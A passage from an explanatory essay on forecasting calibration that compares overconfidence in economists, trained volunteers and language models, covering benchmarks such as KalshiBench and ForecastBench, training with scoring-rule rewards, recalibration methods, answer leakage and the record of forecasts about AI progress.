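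Practice and regular feedback are therefore not enough to make people well calibrated. But the 30-point gap exaggerates the difference between the economists and the volunteers, because the two groups gave their answers in different forms. Economists divide their probability among ranges, such as growth of 0% to 1% or 1% to 2%, and a forecast that is off by a tenth of a point can land in the wrong range.

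The same misjudgment can look several times worse in the survey's format than on a yes-or-no question. Suppose an economist's errors in forecasting growth follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, but she thinks the standard deviation is half a point. If she is asked about a range one point wide, centred on her best guess, she will say 68% and be right 38% of the time, a gap of 30 points. If she is asked whether growth will exceed a threshold, and the threshold is set so that she says 65%, the volunteers' average confidence, she will be right 58% of the time, a gap of 7 points. No threshold would produce a gap larger than about 16 points. Even the 7-point gap, though, is larger than the untrained volunteers' gap of 4.3.

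Overconfidence also varied with how far ahead the economists were forecasting. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, covers the survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. Its author, Marco Del Negro, divided the economists' squared errors by the variance they had expected, so a ratio above one means overconfidence. The ratio was between two and four for forecasts one to two years ahead (the invented economist's is four). It was below one for forecasts less than a year ahead, so the economists were, if anything, underconfident. The long-range estimates are imprecise. The ratio for growth is clearly above one only beyond six quarters, and the ratio for inflation is not clearly above one at any horizon.

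The project's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, well within the period in which the economists were not overconfident by this measure. Tetlock's political experts had also done much worse on long-range forecasts. Short horizons may therefore explain part of the volunteers' good calibration, apart from anything the project did for them.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain how forecasters can look underconfident at short range despite an overall gap of 30 points. An economist might put half her probability on one range and spread the rest widely. If she usually misses that range by a little, she will look overconfident by Campbell and Moore's measure and underconfident by Del Negro's. Del Negro adds that the statistical method for turning the ranges into a variance makes a big difference, especially for long-range forecasts.

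The economists' results also don't show that feedback is useless. Someone who forecasts growth two years ahead waits two years for the answer and makes several more forecasts in the meantime. In the survey, long horizons come with slow feedback, so either could be responsible for the overconfidence.

*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) separates the economists' revisions into responses to public news and responses to private information, and attributes the biases to too much trust in the private information. An economist who gives a hunch too much weight is making a milder version of the mistake of the man in the coin game who took an irrelevant toss for a relevant one. She can see from regular data releases that her forecast was wrong, but not which of her reasons she should have ignored.

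## What the findings imply for forecasts made by AI and forecasts about AI

In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, Moore (2022) argues that people are too sure of their judgments because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. There may be too many to consider, and some depend on facts people don't know they are missing. The theory would explain why the form of a question matters so much. A yes-or-no question shows the forecaster the only alternative, but someone giving a range for the length of the Nile has to imagine what could put the answer outside that range.

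This account should apply to anything that judges from incomplete information, because it does not depend on vanity or wishful thinking. Moore extends it to artificial agents.

### How AI systems do on the human tests

In an early comparison, *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, Wang, Thai and Moore had four AI systems and a group of people name the objects in 1,208 new photographs. On labels given with at least 80% confidence, the systems averaged 90% confidence and 63% accuracy, and the people averaged 94% confidence and 70% accuracy. Across all their labels, though, the systems were overconfident by only two percentage points. Any judge whose confidence ratings contain random error will show overconfidence on its most confident labels, because the error pushes some labels into that group.

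*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, 2026) tested 11 language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. By coincidence, this nine-point gap equals the benchmark from the old hand-picked quizzes.

In one of the tests, LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age. It guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The scoring removes luck because it compares this estimate with the real probability from official life tables. The models' confidence was too high for the one-year margin (34.2%, against a real probability of 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year margin (80.5%, against 92.0%).

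Neglecting ways to be wrong could explain overconfidence on hard questions but not underconfidence on easy ones. Noise can explain both, since confidence that only loosely follows accuracy will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. Michael and colleagues rely mainly on this explanation and add that missing knowledge probably contributes.

Range estimates give Moore's theory better support. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at a 90% target and 64% at a 99% target. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the possibilities and ignores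 the tails, which is close to neglecting ways to be wrong.

Models may also fail to weigh alternatives against each other. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models judged four mutually exclusive answers, so their confidence should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was about 135% to 243% when a user had supplied the answer, and 198% to 315% when the answer was the model's own. The Good Judgment Project's entry form prevented such totals by requiring probabilities to add up to 100%.

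### KalshiBench

Forecasting real events is closer to what forecasters did in the tournament. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from 1,531 questions on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Nel drew 300 that closed in October and November 2025, after the stated end of the models' training data. More than a quarter were about sports, and 40% resolved "yes". Five models received each question and its resolution rules but could not search the news.

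| Model | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence | Published calibration error | Published Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 9.4 | 28.4 | 0.339 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4 | 67.1 | 12.3 | 29.8 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 39.5 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7 | 65.7 | 16.0 | 29.7 | 0.346 |

The last two columns are unreliable for every model but Claude. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly giving the probability that its own answer was correct. Nel's scoring therefore treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes", and a correct, confident "no" received nearly the worst possible score. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen made the same mistake as GPT-5.2 on some questions.

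Nel's figures conflict as a result. In one place GPT-5.2 is right on 33.7% of its forecasts above 90%, and in another it is wrong on 27.7% of them, which would make it right on 72.3%. Nel's conclusion that four of the models did worse than someone who always says 40% (a Brier score of 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale) is therefore unreliable.

The overconfidence column avoids the problem because it counts both 95% for "yes" and 95% for "no" as 95% confidence. All five models were overconfident. Claude's 4.5-point gap could be due to chance, which can move a hit rate on 300 questions by two or three points, but the other models' gaps are too large for that. The project's volunteers had a similar hit rate, 63%, and those who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 points. Claude did about as well as those volunteers, but it answered different questions and, unlike them, could not skip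 any.

Nel also reports an expected calibration error of 3 to 5 points for superforecasters, citing *Superforecasting*, a popular book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. The figure does not come from the 2017 study, which excluded superforecasters after the first year. It also isn't comparable with Claude's 12 points, because each of Claude's ten bins holds only 16 to 42 forecasts. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of probabilities would show an error of about 6 points by chance.

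### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

Newer models have since replaced these five, but the main contests measure accuracy and do not report calibration separately. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters by difficulty-adjusted Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081.

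The gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, first among the AI entries. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

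Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, so the comparison probably understates what they can do. On the other hand, a reader commenting on the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post notes that a single model is being compared with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

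Calibration is also hard to judge on market questions, because the systems have access to the market's price. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that copies the price also copies the market's calibration, so its score is little evidence of how well calibrated the system itself is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August and found none, including the superforecasters' median, that reliably beat the price.

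*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more recent comparison with humans, from a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale unrelated to the Brier score. The difference is far from statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

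### Instructions and training

The hour of training reduced overconfidence among volunteers working alone. The simplest equivalent for a model is an instruction in its prompt. Nel's prompt told models to consider base rates and uncertainty, and to be right about 70% of the time when they said 70%. Four of the five models were still overconfident by nine points or more. But every model got the same prompt, so the test cannot show whether the instructions helped.

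Michael and colleagues suggest prompting models to reflect on why they might be wrong, which helps people. They were somewhat encouraged by "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. On LifeEval, these had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the other models. Nel, however, concluded that reasoning makes calibration worse. That conclusion rests partly on the scoring mistake, but the three models Nel lists as using extended reasoning still have the largest gaps in the overconfidence column. The models in both studies also differ in size and maker, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

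Training on resolved questions has better evidence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The average volunteer in the tournament answered 65. For each question, the model gave an answer and a probability q that it was right, and received a reward based on

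Score = 1 − (1 − q)² if right, −q² if wrong

As with the Brier score, the model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. If the stated confidence is q and the true chance is p, the expected score is 2pq − q².

Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, which makes sense because q then has no effect on the reward. When they used only the score above, the model explored too little on hard questions. The highest expected score is p², so an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of at most 0.0025, and the model gains almost nothing by looking for such an answer. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer raises the expected total to 0.0525 without weakening the incentive to report q honestly.

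A fairly small model trained with the combined reward matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting. People's improvement after calibration training had carried over to other tasks less reliably.

### Recalibrating forecasts afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's output without changing the model. In temperature scaling, they convert each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not, and multiply by a number that would have worked well on past questions. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which corrects a general lean toward "yes" or "no".

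Take a forecast of 95% and a multiplier of 0.8:

- 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94
- 2.94 × 0.8 = 2.36
- a log-odds of 2.36 is odds of about 10.5 to 1, or 91%

This would have suited the tournament's volunteers, who were right 90% of the time when they said they were 95% sure. It is the reverse of extremizing, which uses a multiplier above 1.

The same correction makes forecasts worse when a model is underconfident. On LifeEval's 20-year margin, it would lower a forecast of 80.5% to 75.7%, when the real figure was 92.0%. The models were also underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The correction can also worsen overconfidence, because it pulls every forecast toward 50%. On the one-year margin, it would raise 34.2% to 37.2%, when the real figure was 9.6%.

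Good Judgment describes a possible example of AI underconfidence, from a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest rates. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the AI's forecast was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates. One correct forecast doesn't show that 100% was justified, but moving the AI's forecast toward 50% would have made it less accurate.

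A correction that depends on the question could avoid some of this harm. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to adjust another model's forecast using the text of the question. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions and on how much human forecasters had agreed about them. On 1,614 later questions, the adjusted forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those produced by the standard corrections.

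Epstein and colleagues corrected ranges in a similar way. They measured how far the true answers fell outside a model's ranges on one set of questions, then widened its ranges on another set accordingly. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time then did so. The method is guaranteed to work only if the new questions resemble the old ones, which a forecaster cannot assume when facing an unprecedented event.

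### Combining forecasts

Averaging reduced noise among the volunteers, and it can make even a weak model useful. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined forecasts from four models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The existing forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.076 on the 0-to-1 scale. The best model's score was 25% worse, yet the combination improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%.

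Their method starts from the existing forecast and moves it part of the way toward the model's. If the market's forecast is 70%, the model's is 55% and the weight on the model is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The weight depends on whether the market's forecasts have tended to be too high when the model's were lower and too low when the model's were higher. If the market's errors have tended to go the other way, the weight can in principle be negative.

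When the models were given the market price before forecasting, the benefit of combining their forecasts with that price fell by about half, because their forecasts moved toward the price and so added less information to it.

Combining more forecasts does not always give a better result. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots together almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. Averaging cannot remove errors that the bots share, and bots that use similar models and the same news probably share many.

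### Leaked answers

Researchers often test models on past events because waiting for new ones is slow. If the outcome was in the training data, the model may recall it instead of forecasting it. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, cite evidence that telling a model to answer as if it didn't know the outcome is unreliable, and they chose a conflict that began after the models' training had ended. Web search can also leak answers, because websites update old articles and search rankings reflect later events, so Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly archives of news. The forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as its reason for doubting several earlier claims that models matched superforecasters.

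Leaked answers can distort calibration as well as accuracy. A model that assigns 95% to an outcome because the answer was in its training data will nearly always be right, so its high confidence looks justified. A correction fitted to those results will moderate the model's forecasts too little, or even make them more extreme, leaving them overconfident about events that haven't happened yet.

### Forecasts about AI progress

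People who forecast AI progress usually lack the conditions that the Good Judgment Project's tournament provided. Its questions were open for 114 days on average, and the volunteers received regular scores and could revise their forecasts at any time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, many about the distant future, between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, almost three years later.

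The best-known miss concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. On the tournament's 0-to-2 Brier scale, the two forecasts score 1.91 and 1.67, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5.

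A forecast with a shorter horizon did better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute reported likely parity in July, somewhat earlier than projected but well within the range. In a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary misrepresented the full report.

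The argument over parity also shows how hard it is to write clear questions about AI. IARPA's questions had definite answers, but a forecast that AI would match superforecasters by the end of 2026 would be right by the institute's measure and wrong by Good Judgment's, which would require live competition against people who discuss and update their forecasts.

The forecasters were badly wrong about the Olympiad, but that result is weak evidence about how well calibrated they are in general. Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events would still have a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen, and people would remember that one more than the others.

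Several surprises about AI would be only slightly stronger evidence of poor calibration than one surprise if they had the same cause. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance because she thinks there is a 10% chance of a surge in AI progress that would bring all ten, and that none will happen without it. If the surge comes, all ten forecasts will look wrong, even if 10% was the right probability for the surge. If the milestones were independent, even three of them happening would be surprising, because the chance of three or more would be about 7%.

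The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the Olympiad question doesn't show which group forecasts better either.
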